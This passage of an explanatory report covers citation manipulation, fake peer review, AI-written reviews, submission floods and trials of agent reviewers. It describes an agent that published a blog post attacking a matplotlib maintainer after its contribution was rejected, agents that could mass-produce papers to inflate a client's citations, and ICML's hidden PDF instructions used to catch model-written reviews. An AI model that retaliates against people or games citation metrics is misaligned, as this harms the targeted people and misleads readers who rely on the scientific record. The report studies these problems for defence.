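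Agents could remove that limit by writing far more papers. Under clawXiv's rate limit, an agent could post 48 a day, and each could cite whichever of the client's papers were just short of the next threshold. This is an inference from the costs, and investigators did not find an agent running the scheme on its own in any of the cases above.

The text of fake papers is also becoming more varied. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake manuscripts, have probably relied on templates and swapped a few technical terms, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026). Software can look for the sentences that stay the same. A language model can reword every sentence, and somebody has already done this. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* (2026) describes fake preprints that were reworded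 copies of real ones, with invented authors and irrelevant references added.

The rewording made the copies harder to match but didn't hide them completely. One researcher whose work had been copied quickly found other originals by searching for distinctive terms that a model would be unlikely to change. An agent that wrote papers from scratch would leave no original to find. It could also vary the reference lists, which would defeat the test that exposed the ResearchGate accounts. This would take only a slightly longer prompt, though there is little direct evidence that anyone does it yet.

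The third change would be a feedback loop in which agents cite papers because their inflated citation counts are high, which raises those counts further. The evidence for this is much weaker.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and used six models to fill the gaps with real references. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. The prompts didn't include citation counts, inflated or otherwise, so the models were probably reproducing references that came up often in their training data. The comparison leaves out suggestions that the team couldn't match to a real record, which made up 60% of one model's suggestions.

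A system that searches the literature may behave differently. Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025), in *Making AI citations count with Asta*, compared citations from their AI research tool with those in newly published papers. In the corrected figures from November 2026, the most cited 1% of papers received 10.4% of Asta's citations and 23.2% of the human authors' citations. Asta's citations were therefore less concentrated on a few papers, although its users' questions also affect the result.

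Neither study tested whether buying citations makes an agent more likely to cite a paper. It plausibly would if the agent's search tool sorted results by citation count. The damage would then be hard to undo, because the agent's paper might be honest, and its citation would remain after an index removed the purchased ones. Google's AI Overviews have cited articles from the two fake journals that Richardson found, but nothing suggests that citation counts were the reason.

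### Do the defences work?

The simplest defence is to stop counting citations from unreviewed sources. Ibrahim and colleagues roughly tested this by comparing Google Scholar with Scopus, an index that selects the journals it covers. Scopus was missing 96% of the peak-year citations that Google Scholar listed for five suspicious authors, and 43% of those for five ordinary authors with similar careers. Excluding unreviewed sources therefore also removes a large share of ordinary citations.

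Exclusion does the most harm to fields that publish outside journals. Computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences, and the researchers who spoke to Retraction Watch complained that an index without conference papers gives an incomplete picture of their output. Exclusion also does not stop sellers who use reviewed journals. The company that supplied the 50 citations advertised 22 journals and said Scopus covered 14 of them.

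An index could instead exclude journals that appear on lists of predatory publishers, which charge authors fees but skip the promised quality checks. Those lists disagree badly. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, checked nine of them against other evidence, which supported 98% of the matches for one list and none for three small lists. Matching journals by name also attached evidence to the wrong journal in 19.6% of the references that the software had first labelled predatory. An honest journal could therefore lose its citations because its name resembles a predatory journal's.

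On a platform where agents file directly, excluding unreviewed work might remove almost everything, including careful replication reports. It would probably be better to show separate totals for reviewed and unreviewed citations and let readers decide how to weigh them.

A gentler option is to weight each citation by the standing of the paper or journal it comes from, so 20 papers that nobody else cites would gain very little by citing one another. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something close to this, a filter that lets users count only citations from journals above a chosen impact factor (a journal's average number of citations per recent article), but they didn't test it. Weighting would put newcomers and people in small fields at a disadvantage. If only 30 people in the world work on nitrogen sensors, their journal will never have a high impact factor, however good the work is. Smarsly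 complains that ordinary citation counts already favour senior researchers in established disciplines. Weighting would add to that advantage. A manipulator could also buy a few citations in a respected journal and use them to raise the standing of a whole citation ring.

Detecting dense clusters is more precise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a citation concentration index, or *c*²-index, which is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a researcher at least *n* times. They multiply it by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those papers. The 20-paper ring has a *c*²-index of 19, and all of its citations come from papers that cite the author 19 times, so its score is also 19. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public citation or publishing scandals all scored above 5.

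The *c*²-index would catch a ring as clumsy as that one, but a buyer can avoid detection. The 50 purchased citations came from five papers, so by themselves they can't produce an index above 5. If the seller had spread them over 50 papers, with one in each, the index would be 1, the same as for most honest researchers. That precaution used to take a lot of work because somebody had to write 50 papers, but agents can now write them with little human effort.

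Cluster detection can also flag innocent people. When Erdoğan and colleagues ran their test on nearly 35,000 genuine physics papers, they found 309 groups with matching reference lists. Most were small, and some arose because the dataset left out references to papers outside it. Small fields will tend to produce similar groups because the same few people keep citing the same few papers. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* (2025) points out that a very fast rise in citations is also ambiguous, since it can come from fraud or from some of the best scientists.

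Even a correct flag doesn't show who arranged the citations. The researchers who gained most from the reworded preprints deny any involvement and say they reported the papers themselves. They may well be telling the truth, because anyone could order fake citations for a rival and then report the rival. Discounting the suspicious citations is therefore safer than penalising the researcher whose work they cite.

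Journal suppression does carry a penalty, but it falls on the journal. Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, withheld them from 20 journals in 2025 for excessive self-citation and for citation stacking, in which journals trade citations. Nearly half came from well-known publishers, according to Retraction Watch's *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year* (2025). Suppression gives editors a strong reason to police reference lists, but it also hurts every honest author who published in the journal. Specialist journals are particularly at risk of being flagged wrongly, because if a subject has only two journals, papers in each will naturally cite that journal a lot.

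Agent platforms often have no journals for a citation index to suppress. An index could instead ignore a whole platform, but that would penalize the honest laboratories on it. It could also discount citations between agents with the same operator, much as Traxia would. This second rule is much fairer and would not affect small fields, provided the platform knows who runs each agent.

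## How did fake peer review work, and what does it teach about agent reviews?

Journals have also published bad papers because they didn't know who was behind a review. Many ask authors to suggest reviewers, since editors are busy and may not know the experts in a narrow field. A dishonest author can suggest a real expert but give an email address that the author controls. The editor writes to that address, and the author replies as the expert with a glowing review of their own paper.

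The journals' software did little to prevent this. Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a 2014 feature reprinted from Nature, describes the weakness in ScholarOne, which several publishers use to manage submissions. ScholarOne emailed login details to each invited reviewer, and whoever received them could sign in under the name the author had supplied. The journal had verified only that somebody could read the email, and it assumed that this person was the named expert and had no stake in the paper.

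### Reviewers who weren't there

Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal plant researcher in South Korea, suggested a mixture of real and invented scientists as reviewers for his papers, often with email addresses that led to him or his colleagues. The reviews were believable, and most were favourable with a few suggestions for improving the paper. But they often arrived within 24 hours, and Claudiu Supuran, who edited one of the journals, knew that reviews are usually hard to get. He confronted Moon in 2012, and Moon admitted writing many of them himself. The publisher, Informa, retracted 28 papers. Retraction Watch's *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails* gives a higher total, presumably because it includes other publishers.

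The next case took much longer to investigate. In May 2013 an author told Ali Nayfeh, editor of the Journal of Vibration and Control, that two people claiming to be reviewers had emailed him about his paper. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two had used Gmail. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to the Gmail addresses and also to the institutional addresses of the scientists whose names were on the accounts. One scientist replied that he hadn't sent the email and didn't even work in the field. The journal could have written to the institutional addresses before accepting any of the reviews.

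About 20 SAGE employees spent 14 months investigating. They compared the wording of reviews, the reference lists and the turnaround times, some only a few minutes long, and found 130 suspicious accounts. Sixty papers showed signs of rigged review, a citation ring or both. Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, was a co-author on nearly all of them. SAGE announced the retractions in July 2014, in a news release that infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014) reproduces. For most of the 60 papers, the journal had used only reviewers the authors had nominated.

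In 2017 Springer retracted 107 papers that Tumor Biology had published between 2012 and 2016. The reviewers' names belonged to real researchers but the addresses were fake, according to Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017). Caixin's *Retraction of Cancer Papers Highlights Corruption in Chinese Academia* (2017) reports that the researchers Springer reached confirmed they hadn't written the reviews. Some authors may have paid an editing service that supplied the reviews, so possibly not all of them knew the reviews were fake.

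Springer had already investigated the journal in 2015 and missed most of this. It found the 107 papers only after it began screening new manuscripts before production and found more fake reviewers' names. Some of the fakes had gone unnoticed for up to five years. By then, publishers had retracted about 450 papers for fake reviews.

An editor can prevent this fraud by looking up reviewers' addresses independently or by ignoring authors' suggestions, though such safeguards depend on the editor being honest. Robert Lindsay, an editor of Osteoporosis International, told Nature that he often used the suggestions to rule people out. One author had recommended herself under her maiden name. When the editors don't know any of the suggested reviewers, his journal requires at least one reviewer they found themselves.

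### When the editor is part of the fraud

Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, published many special issues, each a collection of papers on one theme handled by a guest editor. The blogger deevybee (2023) explains that corrupt guest editors could use fake reviews to fill a journal with fraudulent papers and irrelevant citations. Hindawi earned a fee for every article, which gave it less reason to be strict.

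Checking the reviewers' addresses would have helped little here, because the person responsible for the check could be part of the fraud. Hindawi had assumed that its guest editors were competent and honest. *Publishing integrity* (Flintoft, 2024), a set of slides by a Wiley publishing director, describes the old approach as based on trust and tradition, with minimal identity checks for authors, reviewers and editors. *Hindawi's mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (Science Integrity Digest, 2023) leaves open the possibility that some guest editors were careless rather than corrupt.

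Hindawi's investigation began in April 2022, when a chief editor complained about papers in one special issue. Staff found suspicious reviewers there, then found the same people at other journals. Retraction Watch (2022) lists the signs they looked for: reviews with duplicated text, very fast reviews, a few people who wrote many reviews, and misuse of the databases that publishers use to vet reviewers. In September, Hindawi announced 511 retractions across 16 journals.

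That was five months after the complaint. *The Hindawi Files*, by the newsletter writer jamesclaims, dates the start of the fraud to 2020, so it ran for about two years before anyone at the publisher acted on it. The first batch was a small part of the problem. In April 2023, Wiley started on about 1,200 more retractions, all from special issues, according to the *Wiley statement* (2023). By December the year's total had passed 8,000, more than all publishers together had ever retracted in a single year, and Wiley estimated its lost revenue at $35–40 million (both figures are from Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023)). jamesclaims puts the overall count at roughly 11,300.

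Review mills are a newer variation. ISMPP (2026), a society for medical publication professionals, lists them alongside identity theft and the infiltration of editorial boards. Reviewers in a mill paste the same vague comments into one report after another and ask authors to cite the reviewers' own papers. Authors have a strong reason to agree, because the reviewer can influence whether the journal accepts their work. The journal may have verified the reviewer's identity, but it wrongly assumes that the reviewer read the paper and has nothing to gain from it. A template is hard to recognise from a single report, so somebody has to compare reports across many manuscripts, as Hindawi's staff did.

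Publishers are still finding cases. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that in November 2025 Sage retracted 45 papers from Clinical Hemorheology and Microcirculation over doubts about peer review and authorship. The journal was one of 20 that had lost their impact factors that year, and Sage had first investigated it over its citations.

### Real reviewers, machine-written reviews

In all of these frauds, somebody had to write the reviews. A language model can now write them for a real reviewer whom the editor chose independently.

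The best-known figures on AI-generated reviews come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference that makes its reviews public. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through detection software from the company Pangram. The software classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

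Emi also tried the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It classed about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly flag only seven or eight of the roughly 76,000 reviews for 2026, so false alarms probably don't explain the result. However, Pangram sells the detector it was testing, and false alarms may be more common now if people write more like chatbots than they did in 2022. NeurIPS (2026), which has used Pangram on submitted papers, warns that the top score means substantial AI use in many parts of a text, not that a model wrote all of it.

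Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector and ran it on samples of reviews. It flagged 20% of those from ICLR in 2025 and 12% of those from the journal Nature Communications as AI-generated. It flagged only 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022 and none from 2023, so it seems to rarely flag reviews that people wrote. However, it was trained on AI reviews from a single model and may miss reviews that other models wrote. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from successive conferences, so they support each other only loosely.

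Other detectors have done much worse. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a biomedical study in which detectors misclassified 82.8% of AI reviews as human-written.

Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the reviewer had formed an opinion before asking a model to write it up. Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers are leaving the judgement to the model as well as the writing. That is plausible, but reviewers who rely on AI may already be more lenient, or less sure of their reasons for rejecting a paper.

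In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) got firmer evidence by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every paper, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases. That gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a person would almost never use the right one by accident.

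The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

Those 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but the true share of AI-written reviews was certainly higher. The organisers acted only on reviewers who were under the no-AI rule, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. The trap also mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer straight into the form.

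NeurIPS tried something similar later in the year, but it caused more confusion. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. Another reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. The phrases used to detect AI reviews included "The claims of the paper", which many people would write on their own, so a match is weaker evidence than a match with one of ICML's random pairs. Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

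### What the conferences changed

The organisers are trying to keep people responsible for the judgement without banning every use of AI. ICML let reviewers state a preference between two policies. One prohibited language models entirely, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

ICLR decided not to punish anyone solely because a detector flagged their review. Responding to the 2026 complaints, the organisers said they would use detectors to pick out suspicious reviews, which senior reviewers would then check for concrete faults such as invented references. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now also requires reviewers who use AI to hand in their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but the organisers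 can compare it with the final review. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the "original" assessment. The policy forbids this, but the organisers may struggle to prove it.

NeurIPS is testing a more controlled arrangement, in which some reviewers can use a model the conference provides. NeurIPS logs everything the reviewers type and the model answers, with random strings in place of names.

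An older rule in the NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from passing a paper to a colleague or student, partly because the organisers can't check conflicts of interest for somebody who isn't in their system. An undisclosed agent creates the same problem, since nobody has checked who runs it or whether that person has an interest in the paper.

### Three reviews or one?

A platform that counts positive reviews from agents without checking their independence would repeat the journals' mistake. Suppose Petrel's paper on nitrogen sensors has a serious flaw of a kind that a typical reviewer misses 20% of the time. If three agents review it independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw and approve the paper is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they are copies of one agent and make the same mistakes, the chance of three approvals is 20%. If Petrel's own laboratory runs them and wants the paper approved,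 it is 100%. A reader who sees only three positive reviews can't tell which case applies.

Most real groups of reviewers would fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer misses the flaw and *c* the chance that all three share a single judgement on a given paper. The chance that all three miss it is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³.

With *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, this comes to 10.4%, thirteen times the figure for independent reviewers.

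Signed attestations don't solve this. The laboratory can give each of its agents a key, and every signature will be valid, just as each of Moon's reviewers had a working login. Proof of identity is necessary but not enough, since many people in review mills use their real names. Before counting a review, a platform also needs to know who chose the reviewer and whether the reviewer's operator gains from the result. It could still display reviews by the laboratory's own agents, but it shouldn't count them toward the paper's total. Five reviews from another laboratory's agents should probably count as one. The same applies to replication reports.

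Independent judgement is harder to arrange, even between honest operators. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that people and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Criticisms overlapped by 21% between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of people. The AI reviewers used models from three companies, so MoltJournal's practice of mixing model families may help less than its designer hopes.

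All three models ran in the same software, which may account for some of the overlap. Newer models have since replaced them. Overlap can also be a good sign, because two reviewers may have noticed the same real flaw. But a second AI review will usually give an editor less new information than a second human review would. The overlap doesn't show how far to trust any single review.

### Are open agents easier to audit?

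Defenders of agent reviews can reply that the old frauds lasted so long because the reviews were secret. SAGE and Hindawi could investigate because they had private records of who had reviewed what, but outsiders had to work from the published papers. In September 2022 Nick Wise pointed out on Twitter that 10 of the 40 papers in one Hindawi special issue had arrived on the same day, with near-identical email addresses from a university that none of the authors attended. He had good reason to be suspicious, but he couldn't tell from this who had approved the papers.

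Public reviews make this much easier. Emi could analyse every ICLR review without asking permission, and ICLR's organisers acknowledged that openness had let the community see problems that are "only visible at scale". A public log like MoltJournal's should allow similar checks on agents, especially if each entry names the model and the operator.

Investigators can also test an agent directly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers clean copies of papers and had a panel judge whether the reported problems were real. Anyone with access to an agent can repeat the test whenever its model changes, whereas a journal could hardly keep testing its human reviewers this way.

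Agents also have less need for anonymity. A scientist who commented on Retraction Watch's report about Tumor Biology threatened to stop reviewing if journals required signed reviews, because senior colleagues with fragile egos might later judge the scientist's grant applications. An agent has no grants to lose, but its operator may. A small laboratory might therefore be reluctant to let its agent criticise a powerful laboratory.

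Despite these advantages, a public log is less informative if the names in it are unreliable. The 130 accounts at the Journal of Vibration and Control would have looked like 130 reviewers there too. Some of the old warning signs would also disappear. Fast reviews exposed Moon and helped expose the later rings, but an honest agent may finish a review in minutes. Repeated wording is weaker evidence of fraud when many agents run on the same model. The most useful sign left is the pattern of who approves whom, but as with citation rings, that pattern is hard to interpret without knowing who runs each agent.

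Labelling depends on honesty too, and the 506 reviewers at ICML had all used models after agreeing not to. A platform can't force a hidden agent to declare itself, but it can refuse to count any review that arrives without a named operator and a log, so that an operator who hides an agent gains nothing from its reviews.

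## What happened when bots and agents flooded open submission systems?

A flood of submissions, unlike a fake review, does harm even if no editor believes it, because somebody has to read each submission before rejecting it. Some floods are spam, which people send for money or attention without caring whether it is correct. Others consist of honest, mostly correct submissions that arrive faster than anyone can handle them. Floods of honest submissions have been harder to stop, and the clearest evidence comes from a software project that had both kinds within a year.

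### Spam at curl

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and many other programs depend on it. Its maintainers used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, to people who found security flaws. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a security team of seven who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took several of them anything from hours to days, and most reports didn't describe a real security problem.

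Language models made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist. The sender lost nothing if the maintainers rejected it and might earn a reward if they accepted it. The software news site LWN lists several remedies Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project closed the bounty.

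Reports fell at first after curl closed its bounty, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 12 February 2026, though some junk had already reached the new inbox. By April the junk had practically stopped. It's hard to attribute all of this to the closure, because AI tools were improving at the same time. In Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, say they saw the same shift to better and more frequent reports. His poll was informal, but closing curl's bounty can't explain the shift at a project like Firefox.

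### Then the reports got better

The number of reports kept rising after the junk reports had gone. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures from Stenberg quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). During one week in October, about ten arrived each day, roughly twenty times the September 2025 rate.

The curl maintainers couldn't simply discard AI-assisted reports. About 15% of the reports in the spring described real vulnerabilities, and many others pointed to ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. Rejecting AI-assisted reports would also have meant rejecting all of the hundreds of recent reports, since each had involved AI to some extent.

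In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic, whose scanning service it had joined. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, though often ones that no user had run into. Two weeks later, eleven were still waiting for a fix. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the maintainers put them off until after their next release (Stenberg's newsletter, 5 December 2026).

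The project tried three responses to this flood of honest reports. It first stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers recovered and caught up on other work. No emergency occurred that month. But the pause didn't reduce the supply of reports, as became clear in October.

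From 26 October the project asked people to post minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The change seems to have brought in help. By Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and he thought newcomers were finding more to work on among the public reports. He was also spending more time reviewing their code, so some of the work had shifted to review rather than disappeared.

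The maintainers also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes), whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. Unlike clawXiv's 30-minute wait between papers, this limits the backlog rather than the rate of submission. With *n* contributors, at most 2*n* changes can be waiting at once, however fast their tools work, and a contributor with two open can't add another until the maintainers have dealt with one. It's too early to tell how much this has helped.

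Much of this applies to science, especially to correct filings of little value, like Petrel's 400 district papers. But science would probably have a harder time. Many of curl's reports now come with a small program that a maintainer can run to trigger the bug, and nobody can check a claim about nitrogen loss that way. curl also ranks flaws by severity, while researchers have no agreed scale for deciding which papers can wait.

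### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

curl's cap on open changes works only if people can't easily open more accounts. On Moltbook, the social network for agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, they could open as many as they liked. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents but had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The security company found no rate limit on registration, so a short program could have created millions more. If Moltbook had used curl's cap of two, its average owner could have had 176 items waiting.

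The site also had no way to distinguish posts written by agents from posts that people sent with scripts. An early estimate from Tsinghua University attributed 54% of activity to people posing as agents. The flood did more harm to the site's statistics than to anyone's inbox, because outsiders took the number of accounts as a sign of how many independent agents were taking part.

Wiz found that an exposed Moltbook database let anybody copy an agent's access key and post under its name, or edit any post on the site. Moltbook's team closed the holes within a few hours. The repairs didn't limit registration, and the number of registrations had passed 1.6 million within the week, according to Fortune (2026).

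Nobody relies on Moltbook for facts, so the consequences were small. On a research platform, the same security flaw would let an outsider change a number in a replication report that still carried another agent's name. Digital signatures would expose the change, provided the platform didn't keep the signing keys in the same database as the reports. Tallies of favourable reviews could also be inflated in the same way as Moltbook's count.

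### One rejected contribution

A single submission can take up a lot of someone's time. In February 2026 an agent offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library that many scientists use to draw charts. Willison (2026) recounts that it was responding to a request labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the contribution because the project requires a human in the loop. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it in the discussion.

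The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh set out the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and called the project a social experiment. The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words and, when it mentioned comments on its work, usually told it to respond without asking first. The agent's written instructions included having strong opinions and not backing down, but did not include attacking anyone.

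Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He acknowledges that the operator could have invented the whole account.

The project's rule kept the agent's code out but did not protect Shambaugh, who enforced it, from the attack. The agent's account went quiet only after he asked the operator to shut the agent down, nearly a week after the attack. If the operator had stayed hidden, Shambaugh would have had nobody to ask. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica withdrew an article about the incident that contained quotes an AI had made up.

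This single incident is little evidence of how often agents behave this way. Any journal editor would recognize the situation, since rejected authors have always complained. But an agent can research and publish its complaint within hours, and on an archive that keeps everything, it could post the complaint permanently as a review or comment. That is a good reason to let human moderators remain anonymous on platforms where agents have to identify themselves.

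### Letters to the editor

Medical journals publish short letters from readers, and databases such as PubMed index these alongside research papers. A letter is therefore one of the quickest ways to add a publication to a CV. Heidelbaugh, Lee and colleagues (2025), who edit a medical education journal, describe how a person could now use AI to search new papers, criticise each one and write a letter about it.

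Some people appear to be using AI to flood journals with letters. According to McGill University, the physician Carlos Chaccour became suspicious of a letter that cited one of his own papers for a claim that wasn't in it. The letter's author had published no letters before 2025, and then published 84 on 58 topics. Chaccour found another author who went from no letters in 2023 to 234 in 2024, or about two every three days.

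The preprint *Robot pen pals* examines more than 730,000 letters that PubMed recorded from 2005 to September 2025. The yearly average rose in three peaks. The first, in 2013, came from a change in indexing, and the second coincided with the pandemic in 2020. The third came in 2023, as generative AI became popular, and much of it came from a small group of authors who had previously written very few letters. Timing alone can't show that AI wrote these letters, and some of the authors may have used it only to improve their English. But one doctor covered 58 topics in a year, and it's hard to see how anyone could have something useful to say about that many.

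Each letter takes up an editor's time and often that of the authors it criticises, who may feel obliged to reply. A cap at one journal wouldn't help much, because somebody with 234 letters can send each to a different journal, where the editor sees only one plausible letter from one doctor. Researchers saw the pattern only after publication, when they counted letters across journals.

These letters fall somewhere between spam and a large volume of honest submissions, since a letter can make a fair point even if its author mainly wanted the publication. The case applies directly to the scientific record because the letters are already part of it. Agents could spread their submissions across platforms in the same way, so limits would work better if the platforms shared their submission counts.

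### Repositories with volunteer moderators

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has received a record number of submissions, including spam, AI-generated papers and work that isn't research. Its volunteers have no software that reliably identifies these, and no tool for sending each paper to the right specialist, so every moderator looks at everything. The server also began letting authors post new versions. This helps readers, but moderators have to approve every revision. That should worry the designers of platforms like AiraXiv, where an agent can revise a paper after each round of AI comments. If 100 papers each go through five revisions, a moderator who checks every version has to read 600 documents.

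SocArXiv now requires submitting authors to have an ORCID and rejects papers in the arts and humanities, where much of the junk had appeared and where it had no specialist moderators. The narrower scope will remove some work from the queue, but it also excludes honest historians and philosophers, whom SocArXiv directs to another archive. SocArXiv has warned that it may need further changes if submissions keep growing, and it gave no figures on how well the current changes work.

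Figshare, a repository for data, papers and other research files, reports similar pressure. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, its founder, Mark Hahnel (2026), compares this pressure to the growth that led arXiv to cap submissions in October 2026, but doesn't give Figshare's own numbers. He does report that the index Dimensions recorded 154,279 preprints in 2016 and 770,405 in 2025. Much of that growth came before AI could write papers, so AI can't account for all of it.

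Hahnel doubts that more publishing is bad in itself. He imagines 1,000 papers of which 100 are useful, then 100,000 of which 1,000 are useful. Science has gained 900 useful papers, even though their share has dropped from 10% to 1%. That's a fair point, but useful papers become harder to find. If it takes two hours to judge a paper, finding a useful one by reading at random takes 20 hours on average in the first case and 200 in the second. The extra papers help only if somebody can find the useful ones quickly. Hahnel recognises this, and his main objection is to authors who generate another twenty papers before anybody has finished checking the first.

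### Wikipedia's bot policy

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and bots have edited its English edition since 2002 without overwhelming it. This is probably largely because its bot policy requires operators to get approval for a task before a bot carries it out on a large scale.

Suppose an editor wants a bot to repair dead links in references. The editor creates a separate account for the bot and states on its page who operates it. The editor can use a pseudonym but must answer questions about the bot's edits. The editor then files a public request explaining what the bot will change, how many pages it will affect and how often it will run. Other editors can object that the task isn't needed, even if the bot would do it perfectly.

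A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small team of experienced volunteers, can then allow a trial, often of about 50 edits. After people inspect the results, the group approves the task, refuses it or asks for another trial. An approved bot receives a flag that lets editors hide its work from their lists of recent changes. The approval covers only that task, so the link-repairing bot isn't allowed to rewrite introductions.

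The policy suggests that bots make about one edit every ten seconds, or every five for urgent work. If a bot malfunctions or strays from its task, an administrator can block it immediately, without having to show that the operator meant harm.

The speed limit of one edit every ten seconds still allows 8,640 edits a day, so it does little to reduce the attention that bots require. Volunteers save time by approving a bot's task once instead of checking every edit. If they spend ten hours on an application and the bot then makes 100,000 edits, they have spent about a third of a second per edit.

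A bot can pass a trial without a mistake and still make mistakes often, however. If a bot gets a share *e* of its edits wrong, the chance that 50 trial edits contain no mistake is (1 − *e*)⁵⁰. A bot that gets 5.8% of its edits wrong has a 5% chance of passing. Wikipedia can tolerate this risk because editors can easily undo the damage, but an archive that keeps every paper permanently would need longer trials or a way to delay new filings.

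Approving bots also can't settle how much correct material is too much. Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own rules, and the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, allowed a program called Lsjbot to write millions of short articles about species and places. The Cebuano edition's few editors could never check more than a fraction of them.

The policy suits replication reports much better than papers. Petrel's laboratory could apply to rerun published soil science code and report whether the numbers match, and people could check the first 50 reports against their own runs. An application to "write good papers about soil" would be too vague to test. The laboratory should have to repeat the trial whenever it changes Petrel's underlying model, because the old results may no longer apply.

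The policy is hardest to enforce against people who never apply. Someone who pastes a model's text into an article from an ordinary account looks like any other editor, and volunteers have to find those edits one at a time.

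## Can a review or replication report written by an agent be trusted?

Wikipedia's volunteers can judge a bot from 50 trial edits because they can easily see whether each edit is right. The accuracy of a review or replication report is harder to judge, but several trials have now measured it. Agents check numbers against code and data fairly well, but they do much worse when they see only a paper's text or have to decide what a result means.

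### A server with 936 agents

The largest trial ran for twelve weeks and ended with 35 human laboratories running 936 agents on a shared preprint server. According to Maier, whose summary provides most of the figures here, people supplied hardware, budgets and topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data. Most of these tested small open language models, so another agent could check a result by running a program, which is easier than checking results in most sciences.

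The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the numbers were copied correctly, but a rigged experiment can also produce a file that matches the reported number.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, about four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

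An editor therefore learns very little from these referees' objections. If half of the submitted drafts are broken, an objection raises the chance that a given draft is broken from 50% to only 52% (11/21). Sixteen drafts is a small sample, but the referees would have to do far better to be useful for screening drafts. Buying more reviews at a low price doesn't help if they repeat the same objection.

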